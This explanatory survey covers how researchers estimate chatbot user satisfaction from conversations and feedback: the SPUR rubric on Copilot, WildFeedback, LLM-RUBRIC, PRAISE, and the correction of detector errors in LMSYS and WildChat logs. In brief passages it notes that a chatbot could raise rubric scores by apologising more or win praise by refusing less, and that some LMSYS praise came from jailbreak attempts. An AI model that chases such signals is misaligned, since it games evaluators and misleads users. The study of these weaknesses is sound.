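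Nielsen Norman Group's *Can AI Generate Good Designs from Raw User Data?* (20 November 2026) suggests that a person's judgement can help when an AI model designs from user comments. Researchers at the design consultancy had a model create a form for rebooking a cancelled flight and a checkout process for an online shop. For each task, the model made eight designs from about 100 raw user comments and eight from a researcher's findings and recommendations based on those comments. A person scored all 32 designs against a prepared list of criteria without knowing which material the model had used. An LLM judge scored them separately and, after calibration, agreed with the person on about 96% of decisions.

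Designs based on the researcher's synthesis met 77.9% of the criteria on average, compared with 69.5% for those based on raw comments. The gap was 11.4 percentage points for the flight form and 5.5 for the checkout, where the model's instructions already mentioned some of the users' concerns. A few of the flight comments were about loyalty miles. Every design based on the synthesis explained what would happen to a passenger's miles, but none of those based on raw comments did. The raw-comment designs also often failed to address more common complaints. Several people had complained that items disappeared from the cart, yet fewer than half of these designs kept the items and total visible at every step.

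The researcher had used an AI tool for the analysis and then made the final decisions, so the experiment did not compare people working alone with machines. The synthesis also included recommendations, so part of the gain may have come from telling the model what to build. A score against a list of criteria also doesn't show whether stranded passengers would find the form easier to use.

A team that ranks themes by number of comments can easily miss a problem like the loyalty miles, or a much worse one. Suppose a shopping assistant receives 500 comments in a month, and the team rates the severity of each theme from 1 to 5. The numbers in the table are invented, and it omits 47 comments about various minor matters.

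| Theme | Comments | Severity | Comments × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant suggestions | 180 | 2 | 360 |
| Answers too long | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Slow replies | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Wrong delivery cost | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Food containing nuts described as nut-free | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The nut complaint comes last by volume, and weighting by severity doesn't bring it to the top, because it would need a severity above 120 on a scale that stops at 5. Grouping could hide it altogether. If a program grouped it with the delivery cost complaints under "inaccurate information", the team could fix the delivery costs and see the theme shrink by 95% while the dangerous fault remained.

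A better approach is to have a person read every comment that suggests serious harm, however few there are, and to rank only the rest by volume. A language model can pick out comments for that person to read. Suppose it flags 90% of the serious comments and 5% of the others. The reader then gets about 28 comments, of which about three are serious. A precision of roughly 10% would be too low for calculating a complaint rate, but here it only adds a few minutes of reading. If the model's mistakes were independent, it would miss all three nut complaints only once in 1,000 months. In practice, it is likely to make the same mistake on similar comments, so the team should also read some of the comments it didn't flag.

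Frik and colleagues similarly suggest rewording or removing options on the form that people rarely choose, but keeping those for harm and bias even if few people use them. Three comments may also be only a small part of the evidence. Some of eBay's testers looked for a "report" link when the problem was serious, so the team would need to check reports and support tickets for nut complaints too.

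## Bing Copilot: a satisfaction rubric learned from rated conversations

In *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)*, Microsoft also treats what people tell Bing Copilot, the chatbot in its search engine, during a conversation as feedback, because a feedback form works only for users who open it. By early 2024, people had held more than five billion conversations with Bing Copilot, far too many for anyone to read.

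*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), a method for scoring user satisfaction automatically. A language model identifies what satisfied and dissatisfied users tend to write, using conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It then checks for the same signs in conversations that nobody rated.

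### Building the rubric

OpenAI's GPT-4 carries out all three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a rated conversation and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Its instructions are to rely only on the text, not to mention the click, and to answer "NONE" if it finds nothing.
2. GPT-4 condenses these reasons into a rubric. They were too long for a single prompt, so it reads them in batches of 100. After each batch it writes a list of up to ten items, which goes into the prompt with the next batch. Satisfaction and dissatisfaction have separate lists, so the final rubric has 20 items.
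3. For each new conversation, GPT-4 answers yes or no to every item. After a yes, it gives a score from 1 to 10 for how likely that behaviour is to affect the user's overall satisfaction. A no counts as 0.

The conversation's score is then:

R = (sum of the satisfaction scores) − (sum of the dissatisfaction scores)

The score can run from −100 to +100. GPT-4 has to judge the user's messages and use the chatbot's replies only as context, so it doesn't need to determine whether an answer was correct. But a user who is delighted with a wrong answer will produce a high score.

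Lin and colleagues had 50,000 anonymised Copilot conversations. They learned the rubric from about 400 of them and tested it on 80% of the total. They also used three public collections of about 1,200 to 1,700 conversations each. MWOZ and SGD cover bookings and requests for information, and ReDial covers film recommendations. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as an average weighted by class size.

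| Method | Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4 without examples | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4 with two examples | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked criteria | 57.7 | 38.1 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
| Linear model on embeddings | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| ASAP, an earlier specialised model | 58.4 | 52.5 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
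| Reward model | 52.7 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 |

(Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.)

GPT-4 is now an old model, but the comparisons are still useful. Giving GPT-4 two examples made it worse, probably because it relied too heavily on them. The reward model also did badly. Lin and colleagues point out that such models usually learn from people who did not take part in the conversation. On Copilot, though, SPUR beat a simple linear model by only about two points. SPUR's main advantage there is that it gives reasons for a score.

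### Scoring a conversation

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later adapted the rubric into nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. The table lists the main signs beside the closest items in the Copilot rubric.

| | Item | What the user does | Closest Copilot item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Gratitude | Thanks or compliments the agent | Gratitude |
| | Praise | Uses words like "excellent", or emojis | Positive feedback |
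| | Learning | Is curious and pleased about something new or useful | Learning |
| | Compliance | Follows the agent's suggestions | Suggestion acceptance |
| Dissatisfied | Negative feedback | Expresses frustration, annoyance or anger | Negative feedback |
| | Factual error | Points out a mistake or contradiction | Errors |
| | Revision | Asks for a new version or repeats the question | Repetition |
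| | Ignored | Implies that the reply missed the point | Irrelevant information |

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug, and the chatbot recommends bleach. The user replies, "Doesn't bleach ruin wool?" The chatbot apologises and suggests cold water and white vinegar. The user writes "OK, trying that now" and later "Mostly gone, thank you! I didn't know vinegar worked on wine." Under the Copilot rubric, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

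| Item | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "thank you" | +7 |
| Learning | "I didn't know vinegar worked on wine" | +5 |
| Suggestion acceptance | "trying that now" | +5 |
| Positive feedback | "thank you!" | +4 |
| No frustration | No negative emotion anywhere | +3 |
| Correction | The polite question about bleach | +2 |
| Errors | Doesn't apply, because the chatbot apologised | 0 |
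| **Total** | | **+26** |

The bleach advice doesn't lower the chatbot's score. "Errors" applies only when the user points out a mistake and gets no acknowledgment or apology, and a polite correction counts as a sign of satisfaction. A chatbot that apologised more often could therefore score higher without making fewer mistakes. The score also depends on the user's manners. One "thank you!" raises it under two items and doesn't lower it under a third, so the score would be much lower if the user wrote only "stain's out", even though the rug was just as clean.

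Shi and colleagues labelled each message separately and did not use the ten-point scale. Under their scheme, the question about bleach would probably count as a factual error, and the later messages as compliance, gratitude and learning. The conversation would then appear in both the satisfied and the dissatisfied totals, which complicates a satisfaction rate but makes the bleach reply easy to find.

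### The rubric on public chats

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o label 148,715 conversations in which the user wrote more than once, taken from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. GPT-4o found signs of satisfaction in 5,447 conversations and of dissatisfaction in 13,582. Together these are at most 12.8% of the total, since some conversations may have had both. Of roughly 628,000 messages, 1.3% expressed satisfaction and 4.4% dissatisfaction.

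To check GPT-4o's labels, four expert annotators labeled 50 randomly chosen conversations (more than 500 messages in total), with at least two annotators per conversation. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 for satisfaction and 0.54 for dissatisfaction. They then settled their differences, and GPT-4o's agreement with the final labels was 0.69 and 0.50. So GPT-4o did about as well as one human annotator, though the annotators themselves did not agree closely on dissatisfaction.

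GPT-4o also undercounted dissatisfied messages. When it labelled a message dissatisfied, it was right 83% of the time, but it found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages. If these rates hold for the whole collection, about 48,000 messages (7.6%) were dissatisfied, while GPT-4o counted fewer than 28,000. For satisfaction, precision and recall were both about 73%, so misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out. Correcting the undercount would raise the ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied messages from 3.4 to almost 6. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 50 conversations.

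The annotators also recorded which rubric item applied. Half of the dissatisfaction labels were "revision", though some revision requests, as in the vegan recipe example, may only add a preference. Factual error made up 19%, and open anger or frustration about 10%. Among the satisfaction labels, praise and gratitude accounted for half, "getting there" (the user sees progress but is not yet fully satisfied) for 18%, and learning and compliance together for about 7%.

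The labels were used to build a training dataset of 20,281 pairs of replies. In each pair, the worse reply was the one the user had complained about, and the better reply was one GPT-4o wrote to match its summary of what the user had wanted. Training on these pairs raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small open model, from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical problems. But pairs that GPT-4o wrote and judged without user feedback raised it to 30.5%, so most of the gain probably came from imitating GPT-4o. In the same comparison, the advantage of user feedback was 0.3 points for two other models. When each model wrote its own training replies, the advantage was 1.4 to 6.9 points.

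Shi and colleagues also tested whether an LLM judge would choose the replies tailored to users. Without the summary of what the user wanted, GPT-4o often chose a different reply. With the summary as a checklist, it chose the tailored reply more than 70% of the time. This result is partly circular, since the same summary had guided the writing of the tailored replies, but it suggests that an LLM judge's default criteria for a good answer can differ from the user's.

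### Nine questions instead of one

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) found that the much simpler method of asking a language model, GPT-3.5, how satisfied the user was gave worse predictions than guessing the same number every time. Thirteen professional annotators held 223 conversations with chatbots about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and rated their own satisfaction from 1 to 4. The table reports error in rating points as root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

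| Prediction | Error | Correlation with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's most likely answer | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Average of its possible answers, weighted by probability | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Always guessing the mean | 0.82 | – |
| The overall answer, calibrated | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Answers to nine questions, calibrated | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The nine questions covered overall satisfaction and qualities such as naturalness, conciseness, and whether the replies cited suitable sources. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to each possible answer. It might assign 5% to a rating of 1, 15% to 2, 50% to 3 and 30% to 4.

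Calibration means learning how these probabilities relate to the ratings that real people give. A small neural network takes in the probabilities for all nine questions and predicts how a particular annotator would answer. Each of its two hidden layers has the form:

z = σ((W + Wᵃ)x)

In this formula, x is the input to the layer, W holds weights shared by all annotators, Wᵃ holds adjustments for annotator a, and σ is a fixed function that lets the network learn nonlinear relationships. The adjustments matter because one annotator may give a 3 where another would give a 4. The network outputs a probability for each rating, and the prediction is the average of the ratings weighted by those probabilities. If it gives 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% to ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the prediction is 2.9.

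The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of 250 artificial dialogues by 24 annotators, first on all nine questions and then on overall satisfaction alone. Removing the personal adjustments raised the error on the real conversations from 0.42 to 0.60. Dropping the question about whether citations were present raised it from 0.42 to 0.57, while dropping the one about redundancy barely changed it.

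The halved error probably makes the method look better than it is. With a correlation of 0.35, even a well-scaled prediction should have an error just 6% below that of the best constant guess. The constant guess here was the average from the training data, which may have fit the real conversations poorly, but the same mismatch appears on the artificial dialogues. The modest correlation is a better guide to whether the method can tell good conversations from bad ones.

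The questions seem to have been well chosen, because the correlation rose to 0.72 when the network also received the annotators' own answers to the eight narrower questions. GPT-3.5's answers limited the correlation, and a better model might improve on them.

### Cheaper scoring and more detailed comments

Running a large model on every conversation is expensive. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, use one only while developing the criteria. Their system, PRAISE, works as follows:

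1. GPT-4 proposes criteria, such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly".
2. GPT-3.5 writes five messages that would fit each criterion, such as "Thank you so much!"
3. A program converts these samples and the real messages into embeddings and measures how similar they are. Each criterion thus becomes a number for every real message.
4. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learns to predict satisfaction from these numbers. The system keeps the criteria that improve its predictions, tells GPT-4 which ones worked, and repeats the process.

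Scoring a new message then takes only an embedding and a short calculation. On the same three public collections, PRAISE sorted messages into satisfied, neutral and dissatisfied with F1 scores of 57.3, 63.2 and 63.9. The best earlier system scored 54.9, 62.5 and 60.0, and SPUR scored 36.4, 32.1 and 42.3. The comparison puts SPUR at a disadvantage because Lin and colleagues designed it for whole conversations and it has no neutral class. Still, the results show that a rubric for conversations may work poorly on single messages.

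PRAISE can also mistake politeness for satisfaction. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the assistant says the requested dates are not available and offers to check others. The user declines and adds "Thank you". PRAISE classifies the user as satisfied, mainly because of the thanks, although the user has no booking.

SPUR and PRAISE both learn from general verdicts on a message or conversation, while *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) learns from reviewers' comments on particular passages of a text. A language model drafts a rubric from these comments, then uses it to predict what the reviewer wrote about each of the same passages. A second model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the real comment. The first model then revises the rubric, using information about which criterion led to each failed prediction. After ten rounds, the researchers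 keep the version that does best on a separate set of texts.

For research proposals, the first draft of the rubric had five items, such as missing citations and vague methods. The final version had nine, including one for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. On new texts of nine kinds, the average prediction score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the final version. Supplying the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric gave an average of 3.97.

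Most of that improvement came from artificial data. On the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, scores rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for student essays. On six of the other tasks, a language model had written the comments from a reference rubric, and the average score rose from about 1.4 to 4.2. A rubric is presumably easier to recover when the comments were written from one. Real reviewers may not apply consistent criteria, and ordinary chatbot users may be even less consistent.

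### Users who do not click

A rubric learned from users who click a rating may not fit those who don't. Lin and colleagues can't rule this out because their Copilot test conversations also came from users who had clicked, so the F1 of 75.4 applies only to such users. GPT-4 also can extract a reason only if the user wrote something that revealed it, so someone who clicks thumbs-down and leaves without writing anything more contributes little or nothing to the rubric.

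There is some evidence that thumbs ratings and messages give different results. Lin and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect gratitude and negative feedback and ran them on live Copilot traffic for a week. Users gave more positive feedback through the thumbs and more negative feedback in their messages. This could mean that different people use the two channels, or that the same people click when they are pleased and type when they are annoyed. The weekly totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

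Rubrics also lose accuracy in a new setting. Lin and colleagues applied the Copilot rubric to the three public collections and then learned a new rubric for each. The new rubrics raised F1 by 20.8% on MWOZ and by 9% to 10% on the other two. In the MWOZ rubric, 14 items were new, including one for failed bookings. The systems and label sources differed as well as the users, so this is only indirect evidence about people who don't click.

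The Copilot rubric is also likely to produce wrong scores when users leave without commenting on the result. A user who follows the bleach advice, ruins the rug and closes the chat window has expressed no negative emotion, so "No frustration" could add points. "Sudden end", an item for conversations that stop before the problem is solved, might subtract some, but GPT-4 would have to guess that the problem remained.

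This could badly distort a satisfaction rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 conversations go badly, and 50 of the 1,000 users click a thumb. If the rubric catches 70% of the bad conversations among users who click but only 30% among the rest, it will find about 96 of the 300, not counting false alarms. Checking the rubric against the thumbs would still suggest that it catches 70%.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of this selection by using users' own ratings of individual replies. The test covered 6,474 replies to 90 people who were planning meals, gifts, trips or courses of study with a Chinese-language assistant. Scores from a judge modelled on SPUR correlated with the users' ratings at only 0.13. With a judge that also received a summary of each user's earlier ratings and preferences, the correlation was 0.36, after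 an adjustment for how generously that user usually rated.

The correlation probably understates what SPUR can do. The SPUR-style judge could answer only "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", while users chose from five ratings. It also had to judge each reply from the conversation up to that point, whereas SPUR normally uses the user's reactions. The SPUR-style judge had an F1 of 0.30 for detecting dissatisfaction, higher than the other judges that had no information about the user but lower than the personalised judge's 0.37.

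But another baseline suggests that a general rubric misses important differences between users. It reused a score that the same user had given in a similar earlier situation, and its correlation of 0.33 was almost as high as the personalised judge's. Hashemi and colleagues likewise found that personal adjustments helped more than any single question. Both methods need earlier ratings from the same user, so a company can't apply them to people who never rate anything.

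A company could test its rubric more directly by asking users from randomly chosen conversations how satisfied they were and comparing their answers with the rubric's scores. Some would not reply, but the sample would at least include people who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on their own.

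## Open chat logs: the dispute over feedback users give unasked

SPUR learned its rubric from private Copilot conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the work on the same data. Researchers can instead use two public collections of chat logs, but they then have to infer satisfaction from the text alone. They have disagreed since 2024 about how useful users' unprompted remarks are.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) presents one million conversations that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. The conversations took place on a demonstration page for the open model Vicuna and on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, because visitors came to probe and compare the models.

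Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the second collection, *WildChat*, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. It contains about a million conversations from between April 2023 and May 2024. These are probably closer to everyday use, though people with anything private to discuss had good reason to stay away. A later release has millions more, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end and used only conversations from before September 2024. A trend in complaints across the period with the spikes could easily be an artefact.

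### Five kinds of feedback

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) introduced the five types of feedback described earlier, adapting four of them from previous research on errors in dialogue. One of the researchers then looked for these types in the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one user message. The examples in the table are invented and follow a request for a wedding speech.

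| Type | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "I meant a speech for me to give to my sister" | 37 |
| Point out an error and correct it | "No, she's the bride, not a guest" | 18 |
| Point out an error only | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "How long would that take to read out?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

The researcher removed conversations that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. Of these, 77 (35%) contained feedback, with 101 cases in total. Only about a third of all LMSYS conversations go beyond one user message, so the share among all conversations would be closer to 12%.

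The count also depends on how researchers define feedback. A request for clarification may mean that the reply left something out, or that the user became curious. Don-Yehiya and colleagues place this type between praise and complaint but count it as negative. A second annotator relabelled 68 of the conversations, and the two annotators' agreement on whether a message contained feedback had a kappa of 0.65. Where both saw feedback, they chose the same type 79% of the time.

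The researchers expect such feedback to become more common as models improve. They cite the self-feeding chatbot of 2019, for which earlier annotators found 11 cases of feedback in 100 conversations, though the bot made 48 errors. But the users were paid workers making small talk, who had little reason to correct the bot, unlike someone who needs working code. The difference in feedback may therefore come from the task as much as from the model.

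### Correcting a raw count

The researchers could not read a million conversations by hand, so they prompted Mixtral, an open language model, to copy out each piece of feedback and name its type. The results depended heavily on how the prompt defined the types. When the prompt mentioned only signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human annotations. Asking the model to rate its confidence did not help, because it gave the top score to more than 96% of its answers.

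With the five definitions, Mixtral flagged 134 passages in the annotated conversations. Of these, 58 were correct, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 57% (58 of the 101 passages annotated as feedback). It assigned the right type to only 38 of the 58 and never used the label for users who point out an error without correcting it. Some of the false alarms were debatable. When one user asked how the model worked and then whether they could build it on their own computer, Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the annotator considered it a new question.

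The researchers then ran the detector on all 334,319 LMSYS conversations with more than one user message, and it extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback. The test results can turn this raw count into an estimate of the true one. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the misses:

true count ≈ raw count × precision ÷ recall

173,859 × 0.433 ÷ 0.574 ≈ 131,000

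The raw count was therefore about a third too high, even though the detector missed more than four in ten real cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report an uncertainty of about five percentage points for precision and six for recall, and moving both to the ends of those ranges gives estimates from about 103,000 to 160,000. They also tested the detector only on inoffensive English conversations but ran it on all conversations.

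In the extracted data, negative feedback outnumbered praise by about 15 to 1. The researchers find this unsurprising, since a correction may get the user a better answer, whereas thanks will not. The ratio was about 10 to 1 in the hand-labelled sample, but that sample had only nine cases of praise, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio considerably.

Small detection errors can distort ratios like this because praise is rare. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reports that 1.25% of user messages in WildChat's longer conversations contain praise. A detector that caught 90% of that praise and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would report a praise rate of 2.1%, and almost half of the messages it flagged would contain no praise.

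The correction by precision and recall works only where feedback is about as common as it was in the test sample, because precision changes with the complaint rate. A safer method uses recall and the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless messages that the detector flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this method, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which amounts to:

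true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from examples that people have labelled. If a detector with a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2% flags 6% of messages, the true rate is (6 − 2) ÷ (50 − 2), or about 8%. When recall is barely higher than the false-alarm rate, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the estimate becomes useless.

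### How a detector can reverse a ranking

If a detector has the same error rates on two chatbots, its errors partly cancel out when the chatbots are compared without the correction. With a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would flag 68 of 1,000 messages for a chatbot with 100 complaints and 44 of 1,000 for one with 50. The gap shrinks from 50 to 24, but the chatbot with fewer complaints still gets fewer flags.

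A comparison of two chatbots is skewed if the detector misses a larger share of the complaints about one of them. Suppose dissatisfied users of chatbot A mostly rephrase their requests, while those of chatbot B write "that's wrong". A program can recognise a rephrased request only by comparing it with earlier messages. All numbers in the table are invented.

| Per 1,000 follow-up messages | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
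|---|---|---|
| Real complaints | 100 | 50 |
| Share the detector finds | 30% | 70% |
| Complaints found | 30 | 35 |
| False alarms (2% of other messages) | 18 | 19 |
| **Total flagged** | **48** | **54** |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 68 | 82 |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own error rates | 100 | 50 |

Chatbot A has twice as many complaints but looks slightly better in the detector's results. Correcting for the detector's pooled recall of 43% leaves the ranking wrong and widens the gap. Only a correction that uses the separate error rates gives the true result.

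According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), such a reversal requires the part of the measured difference that comes from unequal errors to be larger than the true difference after shrinkage. The ranking is therefore easy to reverse when the models are close, but fairly hard to reverse when the gap is wide. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a good overall accuracy figure doesn't rule out a reversal, because bias can still differ between groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using shared error rates by default and recommends reporting how much the judge's quality differs between the models.

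Following that advice takes a lot of annotation. If split evenly, the 101 cases that Don-Yehiya and colleagues annotated would come to about four for each of the 25 models in LMSYS. They are enough to correct the total roughly, but too few to rank the models by complaints.

### Denser labels, and a problem with praise

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a New York University study, examined the same question with more thorough labels. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. They later dropped one LMSYS conversation because of a labelling error. Two of them independently labelled about 54 of the conversations, and their agreement on whether a message contained feedback had a kappa of 0.70.

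| | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second user message | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

(Messages containing feedback, out of all those labelled.)

By these labels, people still writing after four messages are nearly always reacting to what the chatbot did. The LMSYS figures can't represent LMSYS as a whole because the researchers reused conversations in which the 2024 study had already found feedback. The WildChat sample was random but very small, and almost half of its labelled messages came late in long conversations.

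Other counts from WildChat are much lower. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, GPT-4o classified about 55% of follow-up messages as new requests, which leaves 45% for repeated attempts and praise. Under the WildFeedback labels, only 4.4% of all user messages, including first messages, express dissatisfaction. The studies use different samples and models, but most of the gap probably comes from their definitions. A user who writes "now make it shorter" may be complaining about the length or just moving to the next step of an edit. A claim such as "most users complain" therefore means little unless it defines what counts as a complaint.

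Automatic detection also remained weak. With a new prompt that included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini found 69% of the feedback in short excerpts chosen around known cases. In whole conversations it found only 36%, and 61% of what it flagged was correct. A raw count with these error rates would be about 40% too low, so it would need correcting upward, not downward as on the previous pages. Both detectors were built on the same five types, yet a company that switched from the earlier one to this one would see its complaint rate fall sharply even if users' feedback hadn't changed.

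Even a perfect detector would find only the feedback users chose to write. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations. Claude marked 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those failures the user gave no open sign of a problem, in 12% the problem was visible, and the rest were mixed. Many of the users who gave no sign wrote only one message and so had no opportunity to complain, but even in longer conversations, users gave no open sign in 50% of failures.

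These percentages are based on language models' judgements. Claude assigned the final labels from a summary of signals that three models had found, without rereading the conversation, and the reported agreement is with GPT-5.4 rather than with people. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. Failures became much rarer and most were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so the share of invisible failures is weak evidence of how people would react.

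Chat logs can hide a user's dissatisfaction when the user gives up on a conversation and starts a new one. In interviews for *Feedback by Design*, several people said they do this when a chat goes badly enough. The new chat then looks like a fresh request from a user with no complaints. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses that could connect some of these chats, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* treats them with caution because an address doesn't reliably identify one person.

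Praise has a different weakness, which is that users tend to give it when a model goes along with an improper request. The New York University researchers used their detector to collect 1,000 user requests from each dataset that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random. The praised requests scored slightly higher for toxicity on an automatic tool, and the researchers found this tendency when they read some of them. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its safety rules, and the user's encouragement was part of the technique.

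The study doesn't report how much of the praise was of this kind. In the fully labelled conversations, only 26% of the messages the detector flagged as praise were praise, so the sample must have contained many that weren't. Those errors would tend to make a difference in toxicity look smaller rather than create one. In WildChat, however, praised requests scored slightly higher for quality than random ones. Anyone who ranks models by praise should still check what users were thanking them for, because a model can get some praise by refusing less.

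Most negative feedback seems to have been about poor answers rather than refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies in every group, and they were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

### Rewriting the replies that users disliked

If complaints identify real faults, a model that reads a complaint should be able to write a better reply. The New York University team tested this on 1,000 excerpts with negative feedback from each dataset. Suppose a user asks for code to draw a chart and then writes, "Could you label the y-axis?" GPT-4o-mini answered the original request in two ways:

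1. **From scratch.** It saw only the user's request for a chart.
2. **Using the feedback.** It saw the request, the old reply and the remark about the axis.

A reward model then compared the replies in each pair twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it. The table shows how often the first reply won.

| Comparison | LMSYS, feedback shown | WildChat, feedback shown | LMSYS, feedback hidden | WildChat, feedback hidden |
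|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch vs original | 81% | 89% | 86% | 90% |
| Using feedback vs original | 89% | 84% | 61% | 46% |
| Using feedback vs from scratch | 48% | 44% | 19% | 9% |

Both kinds of new reply usually beat the original when the reward model was given the feedback, but this is unsurprising because GPT-4o-mini was a stronger model than most of those in the logs. The comparison between the two kinds of new reply matters more, and it showed no benefit from using the feedback. When the reward model wasn't given the feedback, the replies that used it lost heavily. That is partly to be expected, since a reply shaped by a wish the user hadn't yet expressed can look odd without the feedback. But even when the reward model was given the feedback, those replies won slightly less than half the time.

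The researchers next trained two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, using about 20,000 of these rewritten conversations in each run. As a control, they also trained the models on replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch to randomly chosen requests. GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks, whose scales are not comparable. MTBench has 80 short questions that people wrote for it, each with a follow-up. WildBench has 1,024 longer and more complex requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them.

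| Trained model and chats used | MTBench: random requests | MTBench: complaints, from scratch | MTBench: complaints, using feedback | WildBench: random requests | WildBench: complaints, from scratch | WildBench: complaints, using feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.53 | **6.68** | **28.9** | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.38 | **6.86** | **28.7** | 28.0 | 23.4 |
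| Mistral, LMSYS | **6.02** | 5.87 | 5.86 | **49.0** | **49.0** | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 5.77 | **6.32** | **56.2** | 51.7 | 31.8 |

On MTBench, using the feedback gave the best score in three of the four cases. On WildBench it gave the worst score in all four, and Vicuna scored below the 26.0 it had achieved before any training. A simpler method that rewarded praised replies and penalised criticised ones also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score, to 21.3 with LMSYS and 24.3 with WildChat.

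One explanation from the study is that WildBench requests are precise, while training on feedback teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. The chart example makes this plausible. Labelling an axis the user didn't mention is harmless, but a model that learns the same habit from "make it vegan" or "shorter, please" may start to ignore what people did ask for. The researchers concluded that user feedback is useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

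### The reply: errors planted on purpose

In September 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues answered that the feedback was good and the judges were at fault. In real logs it is hard to establish whether a complaint is right, so they began with errors that they had planted themselves:

1. They took 500 difficult questions, mainly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3.
2. Gemini 3 Flash damaged each answer in four separate ways, giving 2,000 faulty answers. It reversed a cause and its effect, left out a vital detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users lost its condition and would have deleted everyone.
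3. Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint about each error, explaining how to fix it.
4. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised the faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it.
5. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and decided whether each revision had fixed the error.

People checked 64 of the damaged answers and agreed that 92% were now wrong. In a parallel experiment with creative writing, only 59% of the damaged texts were clearly worse, so the main results exclude that experiment.

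For real feedback, the researchers used 1,000 cases from a collection of public chat logs. They kept only complaints that passed the relevance filter described earlier.

| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real chats, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real chats, small model | 26% | 53% |

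(For the small model on planted errors, the paper's detailed tables give slightly different figures, 49.2% and 80.8%.)

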